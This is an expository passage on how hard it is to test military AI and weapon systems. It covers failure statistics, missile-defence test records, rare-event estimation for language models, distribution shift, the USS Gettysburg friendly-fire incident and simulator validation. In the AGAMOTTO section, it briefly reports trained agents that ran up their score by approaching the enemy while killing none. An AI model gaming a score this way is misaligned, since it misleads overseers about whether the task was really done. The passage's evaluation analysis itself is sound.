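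A low average failure rate can hide a fatal weakness. A system that always fails in one out of every 1,000 combinations of conditions would have a 74% chance of passing all 299 randomly chosen trials. That might be acceptable in civilian use, where the bad combination seldom comes up, but an enemy who discovers it will try to bring it about.

### Aircraft software and driverless cars

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers running one copy around the clock would wait an average of 1,141,550 years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would be 114 years.

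Repairing bugs as they appear does not help enough. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, used data on a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% between the first repair and the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation requirement after 23 repairs. But finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years, because the remaining bugs rarely cause failures.

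Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the estimated average time between failures grew less than fourfold. They also derived a simple rule for an observer who starts with no opinion about the system. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that the system will run for another t hours is:

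t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. Testers would have to watch a system run for a billion hours without failing before they could give it an even chance of lasting another billion.

RAND's *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the trial-count formula to driverless cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of continuous driving at 25 miles per hour. Estimating their actual death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles might be enough for those.

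A developer can run fewer trials by accepting less confidence. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses 50% confidence for components, which would cut the 299 trials to 69. An unacceptable system would then pass half the time, which seems far too often for software that proposes people to kill.

Butler and Finelli found one exception relevant to decision support, for systems that receive inputs infrequently. Flight software handles ten or more inputs a second, so a limit on failures per hour requires an extremely low failure rate per input. A system that handles one input a day can meet the same limit with a much higher failure rate per input. If each test took a tenth of a second, testers could expect to finish testing the slower system in 1.3 years instead of 1.14 million years. Software that recommends strikes is closer to the slower system. It could process 30,000 recorded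 cases in about eight hours at one second each.

As Butler and Finelli point out, someone also has to determine whether each answer was correct. If an analyst needs 20 minutes per case, checking 30,000 cases will take 10,000 hours, or about five years of one person's work. Checking a tracker's answers in a simulator takes almost no effort, because the testers placed every object themselves.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its strictest level but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Showing that software meets even that level's most lenient limit, one failure in 10,000 demands, takes about 30,000 trials.

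### How many live trials weapon programmes run

Missile defence has one of the best public test records of any weapon. The Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2021) lists 112 attempts since 2001 to destroy a target by hitting it directly, of which 92 succeeded. Even if all 112 had succeeded, and all had tested the same system, they would have shown only that its failure rate was below about 2.6%, at 95% confidence.

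The record covers several missile defense systems. THAAD is land-based and defends against short- to intermediate-range missiles, Aegis is mainly ship-based, and GMD defends the United States against long-range missiles. The right-hand column applies the same 95% standard to each record, as if each came from one unchanging system.

| System | Attempts | Failures | Failure rate shown to be below |
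|---|---|---|---|
| THAAD | 16 | 0 | 17% |
| Aegis | 55 | 11 | 31% |
| GMD | 19 | 7 | 58% |

THAAD's perfect test record is therefore compatible with a true miss rate of one in six. The record is also slightly weaker evidence than the same number of intercepts in separate tests would be, because two of the tests had two targets each, and results from interceptors fired on the same day by the same crew are not fully independent.

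The results also depend on which tests the testers count. The agency reasonably excludes four THAAD tests in which the target malfunctioned and nobody launched an interceptor. For GMD, it describes eight failures but its totals imply seven, apparently because an intercept was not an objective of one test. The GMD attempts also mix different hardware. The first seven all used prototype kill vehicles (the part that strikes the target), according to *Ground-Based Intercept (GBI) Intercept Tests* (Lewis and Grego, 2021).

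Newer reports show that most testing happens without a launch. *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, the fiscal 2025 assessment by the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, lists 22 events, three of which involved firing live interceptors. The rest included ground tests, simulations, cyberattack tests and tracking exercises. The previous year's edition lists 33 events, only one of which was a flight test of a GMD interceptor.

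Programmes also tend to run fewer live tests than they planned. The Missile Defense Agency completed only about a third of its planned flight tests each year from 2010 to 2019, according to *Missile Defense* (2020), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. A hypersonic cruise missile programme has cut its planned test flights from seven to five, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026). Five flights without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below 45%.

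The weapons may still be useful. A defence that stops 80% of incoming missiles is much better than none, and a commander may be able to fire two interceptors at each missile. The Missile Defense Agency also uses flight tests largely to check its simulations, which then cover many more cases. Whether simulated trials deserve as much weight as flight tests depends on how closely they resemble combat.

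An intercept test uses a genuine target, so it can reveal a miss but provides almost no evidence about the false alarms that would kill people in an airliner or a friendly jet. Testing for false alarms requires thousands of harmless tracks, which are much cheaper than missile launches because testers can replay recordings of ordinary air traffic.

Combat can supply far more engagements than any test range. Lieutenant General Collins told Congress in 2026 testimony for the Missile Defense Agency that Iran fired more than 100 ballistic missiles on April 13, 2024, and more than 200 on October 1. Iran therefore fired roughly as many missiles in one night as US programmes had tried to hit in two decades of tests. But combat records help only if evaluators can study them, and DOT&E lacks the Army data it needs to assess Patriot's performance.

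### What the formula assumes

The formula treats the trials as independent, so that one result gives no information about the next beyond the failure rate itself. Test data often violate this. Suppose testers collect 3,000 images by taking 30 on each of 100 drone flights. Images from one flight share the same light, terrain and camera. A standard correction from survey statistics gives the effective number of trials:

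n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of images per flight and r is the correlation between results from the same flight. If r is 0.5, the 3,000 images are equivalent to about 194 independent ones. With no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 1.5% instead of 0.1%.

In combat the correlations can be stronger. An enemy may launch 50 missiles of one type behind the same jamming, and if the tracker cannot handle that jamming, it may lose track of all 50. AI agents that work through many linked steps have a similar problem because an early mistake can spoil every later step.

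A second assumption is that the system stays the same. After an update, the old trials are evidence about a different system unless someone can show that the change did not matter. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that rapid configuration changes make it harder to generalise from particular tests. Under the Pentagon's 30-day rule for adopting new models, testers would have to run and score about 100 trials a day to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

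War makes frequent software changes both more tempting and more useful. DOT&E reports that the Missile Defense Agency has been updating THAAD's software in response to real attacks, and says these updates should still undergo operational testing. A commander facing a new Iranian missile may sensibly prefer lightly tested software designed for it to thoroughly tested software that isn't, but trials of the old version don't show that the new one is safe.

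The trials must also have the same mix of situations as real use. For example, software might fail once in 1,000 cases normally and once in 10 under heavy jamming. If 1% of the test cases include heavy jamming, the measured failure rate will be about 1 in 500. If an enemy heavily jams half of the real cases, the same software will fail in about 1 in 20.

DOT&E takes this assumption seriously for hardware. It excluded four missile flight tests of a new Army radar from its assessment of operational effectiveness because they took place in a non-operational setting.

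Finally, the calculation assumes that testers notice every failure. If they recognise only half of the wrong recommendations, they need about 6/p trials instead of 3/p. Combat can violate all four assumptions at once, and the true failure rate will then usually be higher than the calculated limit.

### Designed experiments

Statisticians can choose test conditions so that each trial provides information about several factors. For ten factors with three levels each, a standard design of 27 trials includes every pair of settings from different factors three times. A tester could use it to learn that jamming and old data each double the tracking error, without running all 59,049 combinations.

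The design assumes that combinations of three or more factors add little to what the pairs already show. This is often reasonable for a missile's motor, but Littlewood and Strigini warn that software is different because a small change of input can produce a completely different output. The Pentagon's guidebook lists the same sensitivity among the reasons comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Designed experiments are good at finding which conditions matter but much worse at showing that a failure is rare, since 27 trials without a failure still leave open a failure rate of about 10%.

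Testers can also get more out of each trial by measuring how close the system came to failing. The missile crew had 50 seconds to launch. If the times in 30 trials followed a bell curve with an average of 35 seconds and a standard deviation of 3, the crew would be late only about once in 3.5 million attempts. But the curve is fitted to ordinary attempts. If one operator in 1,000 misreads the screen and takes two minutes, 30 trials will probably not include that error, and the estimated failure rate will be several thousand times too low.

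### Importance sampling and rare failures of language models

Importance sampling means testing dangerous situations more often than they occur and then correcting for this. If f(x) is how often a situation x arises in real use and g(x) is how often the testers choose it, the estimated failure rate is:

(1/n) × the sum of f(x)/g(x) over all failed trials

Suppose heavy jamming occurs in 1% of engagements, and a system fails in 5% of those and never in any others. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 2,000, so random testing would produce one failure per 2,000 trials on average. Testing only under jamming would produce one per 20 trials, a hundred times as many, and the measured failure rate would then be multiplied by 1% to estimate the overall rate. That estimate is accurate only if the 1% figure is correct and the system never fails in the situations that weren't tested.

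Researchers have recently adapted such methods to language models, which can give different answers to the same input. As with missiles, the basic difficulty is that an event with probability μ appears only about once in 1/μ ordinary runs, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with harmful outputs that occur between once in 100,000 and once in a billion runs, so rarely that ordinary sampling takes too much computing.

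That paper divides the path to a rare output into levels and multiplies the probabilities of getting from each level to the next. If there were five levels and a 1 in 10 chance of passing each, the output would have a probability of 1 in 100,000. Testers could estimate each step from perhaps a thousand runs. However, wrong assumptions behind the levels can distort the result. Treating a model's internal signals as independent, when they are not, usually made the estimates too high. In a safety test, overestimating the risk is better than underestimating it, although it could keep a good system out of use.

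*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that pauses the model partway through its answers and uses more of the remaining computing on those that seem to be heading towards the failure. The method identifies these answers from the model's internal activity, so it doesn't require training a second model. On safety-related tasks it was more efficient and reliable than ordinary sampling, for both small and large models. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) uses similar tools from statistical physics and computational chemistry, where scientists have long had to simulate very rare events.

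*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), which studies models trained further for a particular task, cites a 2025 paper on forecasting rare behaviours and a post that claims in its title to make predictions "with 30× fewer rollouts" (complete runs of the model). A 30-fold reduction would cut 3 million trials to 100,000.

These methods have two serious gaps for military use. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* estimates how often a model fails on one fixed input, but the risk in use is an average over all the inputs that arise in a war. A precise failure rate for one intelligence report is little help if nobody knows what the next report will contain. The methods also need a failure that a computer can recognise, such as a forbidden phrase, but a recommendation to strike the wrong building may look exactly like a recommendation to strike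 the right one.

### Searching for failures and planting them

Testers can try to make the system fail instead of sampling cases at random. A search program might alter an image of an ambulance step by step until the detector labels it a missile launcher. Such a search can find a weakness in an hour that random testing would miss for years. One confirmed failure may be enough to reject the system or restrict its use.

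A deliberate search for failures gives little information about how often they occur in use. Finding one after 500 attempts does not mean the failure rate in use is 1 in 500, because the search targets cases likely to cause failure. If the search finds nothing, the system may be robust or the search may be weak. Testers can check whether the search is weak by running it on a system with known flaws.

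Engineers usually repair the faults a search finds, and then they have a new system to test. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a bad repair can add a fault worse than the one it removed. The only way they saw to gain confidence in a repair was to run the software for a long time afterwards without the repair causing a failure.

Testers can check whether a safeguard works by causing faults on purpose, which is called fault injection. For example, to show that reviewers miss fewer than 10% of an AI's wrong recommendations, the threshold for the weakest industrial safety level, testers need to see them catch 29 out of 29. If 2% of recommendations are wrong, reviewers would have to check about 1,450 to encounter 29 wrong ones, but testers could plant 29 in a much smaller set. However, the planted mistakes must be as hard to spot as real ones, and reviewers who know they are being tested may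 look more carefully than they would late at night during a war.

### Earlier evidence and separate parts

Bayesian statistics lets testers combine new trials with what they already know. One simple method treats earlier evidence as successful trials that the system has already completed. If a previous version of the system passed 200 trials and engineers think each is worth half a new one, the number of new trials needed falls from 299 to 199.

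The result then depends on the figure of one half. Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are, and the problem is surely harder for a retrained neural network. They also calculated how much confidence a developer's good record justifies. If all n systems built with a method have succeeded, an observer with no other knowledge should put the chance that the next one succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 92%, which is encouraging but far from proof that fatal errors are rare.

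In one example, an observer wants to be 50% confident that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but is willing to test it for only 1,000. The observer must be almost that confident before testing begins. If the observer states that initial belief openly, the method still has an advantage, because a critic can see how much of the conclusion came from the trials and how much from the engineers' opinion.

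Another option is to test parts separately and multiply their failure rates. If two independent checks each fail once in 1,000 times, both will fail together once in a million, and about 3,000 trials of each could replace 3 million of the pair. But testing each check separately does not show that they are independent. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard, so an input that defeats one version is likely to defeat the next. Two AI models trained on similar images would probably share some of their mistakes too.

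Mathematical proof can cover every input, and the Pentagon's guidebook recommends it alongside physical testing. It suits precise rules, such as one that blocks any strike inside a marked area. But a proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, so it cannot show that the marked area includes every hospital.

Porter and colleagues suggest a way to collect more trials. They compare a risky system to a medical resident, who learns every skill but at first performs only the safest ones under supervision. The military would field the system's least dangerous function first, and the system would record what it would have done with the others. At the Iran campaign's average of 340 targets a day, software that recorded a recommendation for each target without showing it to anyone would complete 7,800 trials in 23 days. The cases would come from actual combat, though analysts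 would still have to establish the truth about every one. Because nobody would see the recommendations, the trials could not show what a hurried crew would have done with them.

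## Why test conditions differ from combat

A long run of error-free trials shows only how a system performs in similar conditions. Distribution shift is a difference between the data or conditions used to build and test a system and those it encounters in use. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, treats it as certain that AI models in service will encounter conditions absent from their training data.

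### A missile seen from a new angle

The best-known military example dates from 2021, when Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a Defense One story, the program first did well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It was then right only about 25% of the time on data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly above.

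The 90% in the headline was the program's confidence in its own answers, not an earlier test score. Simpson gave no accuracy figure for the original conditions, so we don't know how far accuracy fell. The overconfidence may have been more dangerous than the errors, because an operator who trusted the 90% would expect 10 wrong labels in every 100 when there were actually 75.

The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test could not show which change made the program perform worse. Simpson blamed the training data and thought the Air Force should keep developing such programs. The story is now mainly of historical interest.

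### Newer measurements

Recent experiments separate the causes better. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 photographs of military vehicles without camouflage, then tested it on real photographs of camouflaged ones. They scored it from 0 to 100 on how well it labelled the vehicles and how accurately it placed boxes around them. They also trained versions on sets of images in which a quarter were copies with either black bars or AI-drawn camouflage added over the vehicles.

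| Training images | No camouflage | All camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs only | 86.6 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| With black bars | 87.5 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| With AI-drawn camouflage | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| With AI-drawn camouflage, after tuning on real examples | 86.1 | 67.5 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 |

A tester who used only pictures of uncamouflaged vehicles would have rated all four detectors about equally.

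The best of these methods recovered less than half of the loss. It also failed on multi-spectral camouflage, which is meant to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor. The image-editing AI drew this camouflage unconvincingly, and training on its pictures seems to have made the detector slightly worse. The score recovered only after the researchers tuned the image editor on 14 pairs of images based on real photographs of such camouflage. A force that has never seen an enemy's new camouflage may therefore be unable to prepare for it with synthetic pictures. The experiment used one type of detector and 303 camouflaged test photographs, mostly close-ups from ground level, so detecting vehicles from a distant drone could well be harder.

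Infrared images show a similar pattern. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) tested vehicle detectors on drone footage from two unfamiliar settings. Adding greyscale versions of colour pictures from the new setting raised the scores by 8.5 and 8.1 points, while adding real infrared images from that setting raised them by 16.7 and 26.7 points.

Some shifts reduce performance to almost nothing. *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) tested one detector on four sets of images and measured, from 0 to 1, how well the pixels it marked overlapped with the true target. It scored 0.608, 0.291, 0.543 and 0.001, the last on images of tiny ships seen from space. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) describes radar images as also highly sensitive to changes of sensor, resolution and viewing angle, much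 as in Simpson's example. Hofmeijer and Fokkinga (2026), in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, add weather and surroundings to the list, and note that little research addresses how to make detectors in particular cope with new settings.

According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and a 2026 Air Force Times article cites, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, while human analysts did so 84% of the time. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. The detectors have probably improved since then, but the gap between good and bad conditions matters for any version.

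Testers who know a detector's accuracy in good and bad weather can adjust its overall score for a campaign with more bad weather, just as they could for heavier jamming. They cannot do this for a decoy nobody has seen before, because they have no accuracy figure for it.

### What testers cannot easily reproduce

Driverless-car companies can collect data much more easily than armed forces can. Their cars drive on public roads every day, and some record the moments when the driver and the AI disagree, which are especially useful for retraining. Military units at the front often lack the bandwidth to send such recordings home, as the National Academies point out. In peacetime there may be nothing to record, since pictures of Russian or Chinese missiles are much harder to get than pictures of pedestrians.

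Testers can learn a lot from combat data when it is available. DOT&E reports that the Missile Defense Agency analysed how its systems performed in real events in fiscal 2025, a year that included the 12-day war between Iran and Israel. The analysis led to software improvements and identified features to add to the test programme, but it came after crews had relied on the systems.

Unlike traffic or weather, an enemy also changes its methods to counter whatever works against it. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half the targets because the rest are camouflaged. He thinks it works well in large offensives against targets in the open. A test against uncamouflaged vehicles could therefore predict performance fairly well on the first day of a war but poorly a month later, when the enemy has had time to adapt.

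DOT&E has warned since fiscal 2021 that adversaries develop missile threats faster than the Pentagon develops flight-test targets and simulated threats to represent them. It recommends that the Missile Defense Agency look into targets with adjustable characteristics, so that testers can quickly explore many possible variants. Such targets would help with variations on known missiles, but less with threats that testers haven't anticipated.

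Combat damages and jams equipment, while a test often begins with everything in working order. A system may also depend on data from another ship, service or country, each of which updates its equipment on its own schedule. DOT&E lists interoperability among the five main challenges for US missile defence. In February 2024, according to Business Insider, a German warship in the Red Sea mistakenly fired at an American Reaper drone, but a fault in the ship's radar kept the missiles from reaching it.

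GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (2026) explains that safety rules can also rule out realistic self-defence tests on ships with crews aboard. The Navy instead uses a remote-controlled former destroyer, the ex-*Paul F. Foster*, for some live firings. The ship has served for nearly 50 years and was last in dry dock for maintenance in 2012. During one cleaning job, low-pressure water blew a hole in a tank. Navy acquisition officials told GAO that they had no requirement for such a ship after fiscal 2029, but the Navy's operational testers and DOT&E said that they would still need one. The Navy had no clear plan to replace it.

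Practical problems also limit testing. Environmental rules that protect marine mammals can restrict a test, bad weather can cancel it, and one test plan that GAO reviewed lacked the right target because the Navy had not developed it.

Finally, testers cannot let a mistake kill anyone. They can fly a friendly jet towards a ship and record whether the crew decides to shoot, but they cannot let the crew fire a live missile at it. Everyone taking part knows that nobody will die whether the crew decides to shoot or hold fire.

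### The USS *Gettysburg*, December 2024

Several of these conditions occurred together on the night of December 21–22, 2024, when the American cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 Super Hornet over the Red Sea and nearly hit a second. The Navy released its investigation a year later. The ship used Aegis, an automated combat system that connects radars, computers and missile launchers. Aegis isn't modern AI, and people made the decision to fire. But like users of newer systems, they had to decide whether to trust a picture on a screen when they had little time to check it.

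*Gettysburg* was responsible for the air defence of the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* and its accompanying ships, but it had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with them. It rejoined the carrier in the Red Sea three days before it shot down a US Navy F/A-18, and it took no part in planning the ships' first attack on the Houthis, the armed group that controls much of Yemen. These details come from *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, an article in the defence news outlet TWZ.

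Two systems that help the crew of *Gettysburg* recognise friendly aircraft had been failing for weeks. Link 16, a radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, repeatedly dropped out. Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a coded signal to an aircraft and recognises the reply of a friendly transponder, sometimes showed old data or failed to match its results with other tracking data. Crew members did not properly report these faults up the chain of command.

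Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reconstructs the evening from the 152-page investigation. The strikes began at around 5 p.m. Greenwich time on December 21. Link 16 went down at about 6 and came back just after 9. The Houthis responded sooner than expected, so commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. This surprised *Gettysburg*'s captain, who called superiors to raise concerns. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* cites a US official as saying that the group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones and had reports of more drones in the air.

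As the jets flew back to the carrier, the shift changed in *Gettysburg*'s combat information centre, the room from which the crew fights the ship. The new operators did not know the IFF system was faulty, according to The Washington Times (2025). Observers aboard the cruiser believed all the friendly aircraft had landed, and the remaining jets appeared on the screens as unknown contacts.

Two other sources of information were weaker than usual. The cruiser's helicopter was landing, so the crew had to reduce the main radar's coverage until shortly before the shots. An E-2D Hawkeye, an aircraft that uses a large radar to watch the sky around the carrier, was overhead but had radar problems.

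Between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m., *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at two Super Hornets that its crew had mistaken for cruise missiles. The two aviators in the first jet saw a missile climb and assumed it was meant for a drone. Then it turned towards them, and they ejected just before it hit. The crew of the second jet saw the explosion and accelerated away from the other missile, which passed one or two plane-lengths behind them and exploded in the water. *Gettysburg* also targeted a third Super Hornet but didn't fire.

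At 11:25 the carrier group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on a contact that the crew had identified as a cruise missile. Then someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain still gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes, though all four aviators survived.

The investigators concluded that the captain's decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to the ship, and that action at several levels could have prevented it. The Navy's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), cites too little joint training, too little cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup" (colleagues who speak up) on the cruiser. It leaves out the faulty equipment, but a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet. The Navy has since spent more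 than $55 million to correct deficiencies in Aegis. *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* (TWZ) reports that *Gettysburg* was the first cruiser of its class to complete a major modernisation, so old age is a poor explanation for the faults.

### What an acceptance test would have needed

An acceptance test with working equipment and a rested crew who knew the flight plan might well have gone perfectly. To reveal the danger, testers would have needed conditions closer to these:

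| What happened that night | What a test would have had to include |
|---|---|
| The new shift did not know that the IFF system was faulty | An unannounced IFF fault, followed by a change of shift |
| Link 16 was down for about three hours | A long outage, then a recovery that leaves the crew unsure how far to trust the network |
| The helicopter landing reduced radar coverage | Contacts that need identifying soon after full coverage returns |
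| The Hawkeye had radar trouble | No reliable outside source with which to check |
| Friendly jets returned after a missile and drone attack | Friendly jets mixed with hostile missiles and drones |
| Commanders changed the jets' tasks in flight | Aircraft that do not follow the plan the crew has seen |
| The cruiser had rarely worked with the group | Ships and aircrews that barely know one another |

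Testers could fairly easily arrange any one difficult combat condition, but random testing is less likely to produce several at once. If four conditions each occurred independently on one night in ten, all four would coincide on only one night in 10,000. In a real battle such conditions tend to occur together, because heavy fighting wears out equipment, disrupts plans and exhausts crews at the same time. Testers therefore have to combine them deliberately.

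Exercises with partner ships can reveal some of these problems. In March 2025 the Navy tested a version of Aegis on USS *Chosin*, a cruiser of the same class. DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program* reports that tracking exercises, some with a destroyer on a shared radar network, revealed performance problems in Aegis and the network. Mechanical and electrical faults aboard the cruiser then cut the test short. DOT&E still lacked the data to determine whether that series of Aegis versions was effective.

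An operational test is supposed to show what ordinary crews do with a system, even when they ignore procedures. Several pieces of information indicated that the jets were friendly, and a better-drilled crew might have held fire. But this was not the first such mistake. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes a similar one in 2003, when a US Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile. Switching Aegis off that night would not have been safe either, since the Houthi missiles were real.

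### How a simulation works

Simulators let testers combine conditions that would be too dangerous or expensive to arrange at sea. A simulation of a ship's air defence typically repeats these steps many times a second:

1. A threat model moves each missile, drone or aircraft along its path and works out how visible it is to radar.
2. An environment model adds weather, reflections from the sea, jamming and other traffic.
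3. A sensor model turns all this into the imperfect measurements that a real radar would report.
4. The ship's software, ideally the same version that the fleet uses, processes the measurements and updates the display.
5. A real crew, or a model of one, decides what to do.
6. An interceptor model calculates whether a shot hits and what debris it leaves.

Before testers rely on a simulator's results, engineers verify that its code does what its designers intended. They then validate the simulator by comparing its results with live trials. Finally, an authority accredits it for a stated use.

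In the missile-defence example, the simulated missile appears at 27 km and the crew has 30 seconds to decide. To validate the simulator, engineers would fly a target missile towards a real radar several times, reproduce those flights in the simulator and compare the detection distances. Suppose the real radar detects the target at an average of 24 km. At 300 metres per second, the missile would cover the missing 3 km in 10 seconds, so crews in combat would have only 20 seconds to decide. A crew that always fires after 25 seconds would therefore pass the simulator test even though it would fire too late in combat.

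Engineers would then correct the radar model until it gives 24 km. They also need to check it against flights they did not use for the correction, because a model can match the data it was fitted to and still be wrong elsewhere.

DOT&E considers simulation necessary because safety, security, cost and logistics all limit live testing. A well-validated simulator can also reduce the number of live tests needed. GAO describes a Navy simulator that has cut that number by at least half, but it took decades of steady funding and data collection to build.

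### Why validation is weakest for rare events

Live trials can validate a simulator only for events that happen in them. If a dangerous radar error occurs once in 1,000 engagements, 20 live trials have about a 2% chance of including it. Engineers will probably have no real example to compare with the simulator, and may not know that the error exists.

More simulated runs do not solve this. If the simulator leaves out the cause of that error, testers could run it a million times without a failure. The trial-count formula would then give an upper limit of about 1 in 330,000 for the failure rate, even though the true rate is 1 in 1,000. The formula accounts only for chance variation in the sample, so it cannot correct for a cause of failure that the simulator omits.

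US missile-defence models have gaps in some of the areas that matter most in a large attack. DOT&E says independent reviewers still need to establish whether the models adequately represent electronic attack, countermeasures and realistic numbers of incoming missiles. More models have passed such reviews than before, but there is still no accredited model for Patriot and no validated model of the debris left by an interception. Debris could matter if fragments of the first missile make it harder for the radar to find the second.

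Simulators can also become available later than the ships they are meant to help test. The Navy took delivery of the first destroyer with the newest version of Aegis in June 2023, but it does not expect to accredit the simulation test bed for that version until fiscal 2028. GAO warns that when testing runs late, sailors may first learn a ship's limits during training or its first deployments.

Testers can reduce the problem by validating the parts of a rare event separately. They could measure how a real radar behaves under jamming, how often an IFF system fails, and how long crews take to notice the failure, then combine the three in a simulator. This is much better than guessing, but it doesn't validate the combination, which is what caused the harm on *Gettysburg*.

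### AGAMOTTO, a simulator for small units

Simulation can also be part of a decision-support system. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a prototype from the US Army Cyber Institute at West Point that lets a small-unit leader try out a plan before carrying it out. The prototype takes the unit's route and the expected enemy position from an Army planning app and recreates them in a simulator built on a video-game engine. In a second mode, AI agents practise the mission repeatedly to look for a better course of action.

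The trial scenario pits two squads of about ten soldiers each against each other in a digital copy of Razish, a mock village at an Army training centre in California. Corbett requires results within six hours, roughly the time a small unit has for planning, on a computer that costs $4,000 to $5,000.

Soldiers in the simulator can't send scouts ahead, use drones, call in mortars, or take cover inside buildings. They move in fixed formations without bounding, in which one group moves while another covers it. The scenario has no vehicles, artillery or aircraft, and the prototype does not use the simulator's weather effects. Corbett acknowledges that the results can be shallow but thinks they can still help estimate movement times, firing ranges and possible casualties.

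Movement times seem the most trustworthy of these. Omissions such as drones and mortars could easily reverse a comparison between two routes. A direct route across open ground might rank first in the simulator because it is quick, but be the worst choice against an enemy with a drone and a mortar. Adding these weapons would make the simulation more realistic but also slower, and the six-hour limit restricts how much can be added.

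The attempt to generate plans has not worked so far. Corbett trained the agents in five ways, each taking 2.6 to 3.8 hours, well within the limit. None reached the ratio of enemy losses to friendly survival that would count as success. The version with the highest average score, 8.66 points, killed no enemies at all. The scoring rules also award points for moving closer to the enemy, and these apparently made up most of the total. Someone who looked only at the score would have thought the agents were learning to win. Corbett now proposes to start the training from the leader's own plan, but the project has not yet tested this.

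The successful part of the trial showed that AGAMOTTO can copy a squad and its route into the simulator and move the squad along it. This tests the data transfer but gives little evidence of whether a real squad would have the same outcome. Corbett plans an evaluation with people. Because Razish is a real place, soldiers could walk the simulated routes and compare their times with the predictions in a day or two. The casualty predictions will be much harder to validate, since no exercise can fire real bullets at soldiers.

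## Judging whether a fast recommendation was right

Even a test that closely resembles combat is useful only if testers can tell right answers from wrong ones. They score a system's output by comparing it with a reference answer, the answer they treat as correct. This is fairly simple for a radar track, because testers on a test range know whether the object is hostile. It is harder for a plan, which has no single reference answer.

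Suppose a disabled warship is drifting near a hostile coast. Sending fighters to protect it would give a 90% chance of saving the ship, but two aviators would die on average. Sending a destroyer would give a 70% chance, and probably no one would die in the attempt. If 40 sailors are still aboard and would die with the ship, the fighters would save eight more of them on average than the destroyer would, so the fighters are the better choice. If the sailors have already left, two aviators would die on average for a better chance of saving an empty ship, and commanders could reasonably disagree about whether to send the fighters. Testers who made the destroyer their reference answer would mark the fighters wrong in both cases.

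### Why results are a poor guide

Testers can't reliably judge a recommendation by how the plan turns out, because a good decision can end badly. If the firing threshold is 91%, a crew should fire at an object that is 95% likely to be hostile, but about one such shot in 20 will be at something harmless. A reckless crew can also look as good as a careful one on a night when every contact is a missile.

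Chance also hides differences between plans. Suppose plan A works 80% of the time and plan B 60%. If testers could try each plan once, A would succeed and B fail in only 32% of cases. Both plans would get the same result in 56% of cases, and B would look better in the remaining 12%. Testers would need about 80 trials of each plan to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

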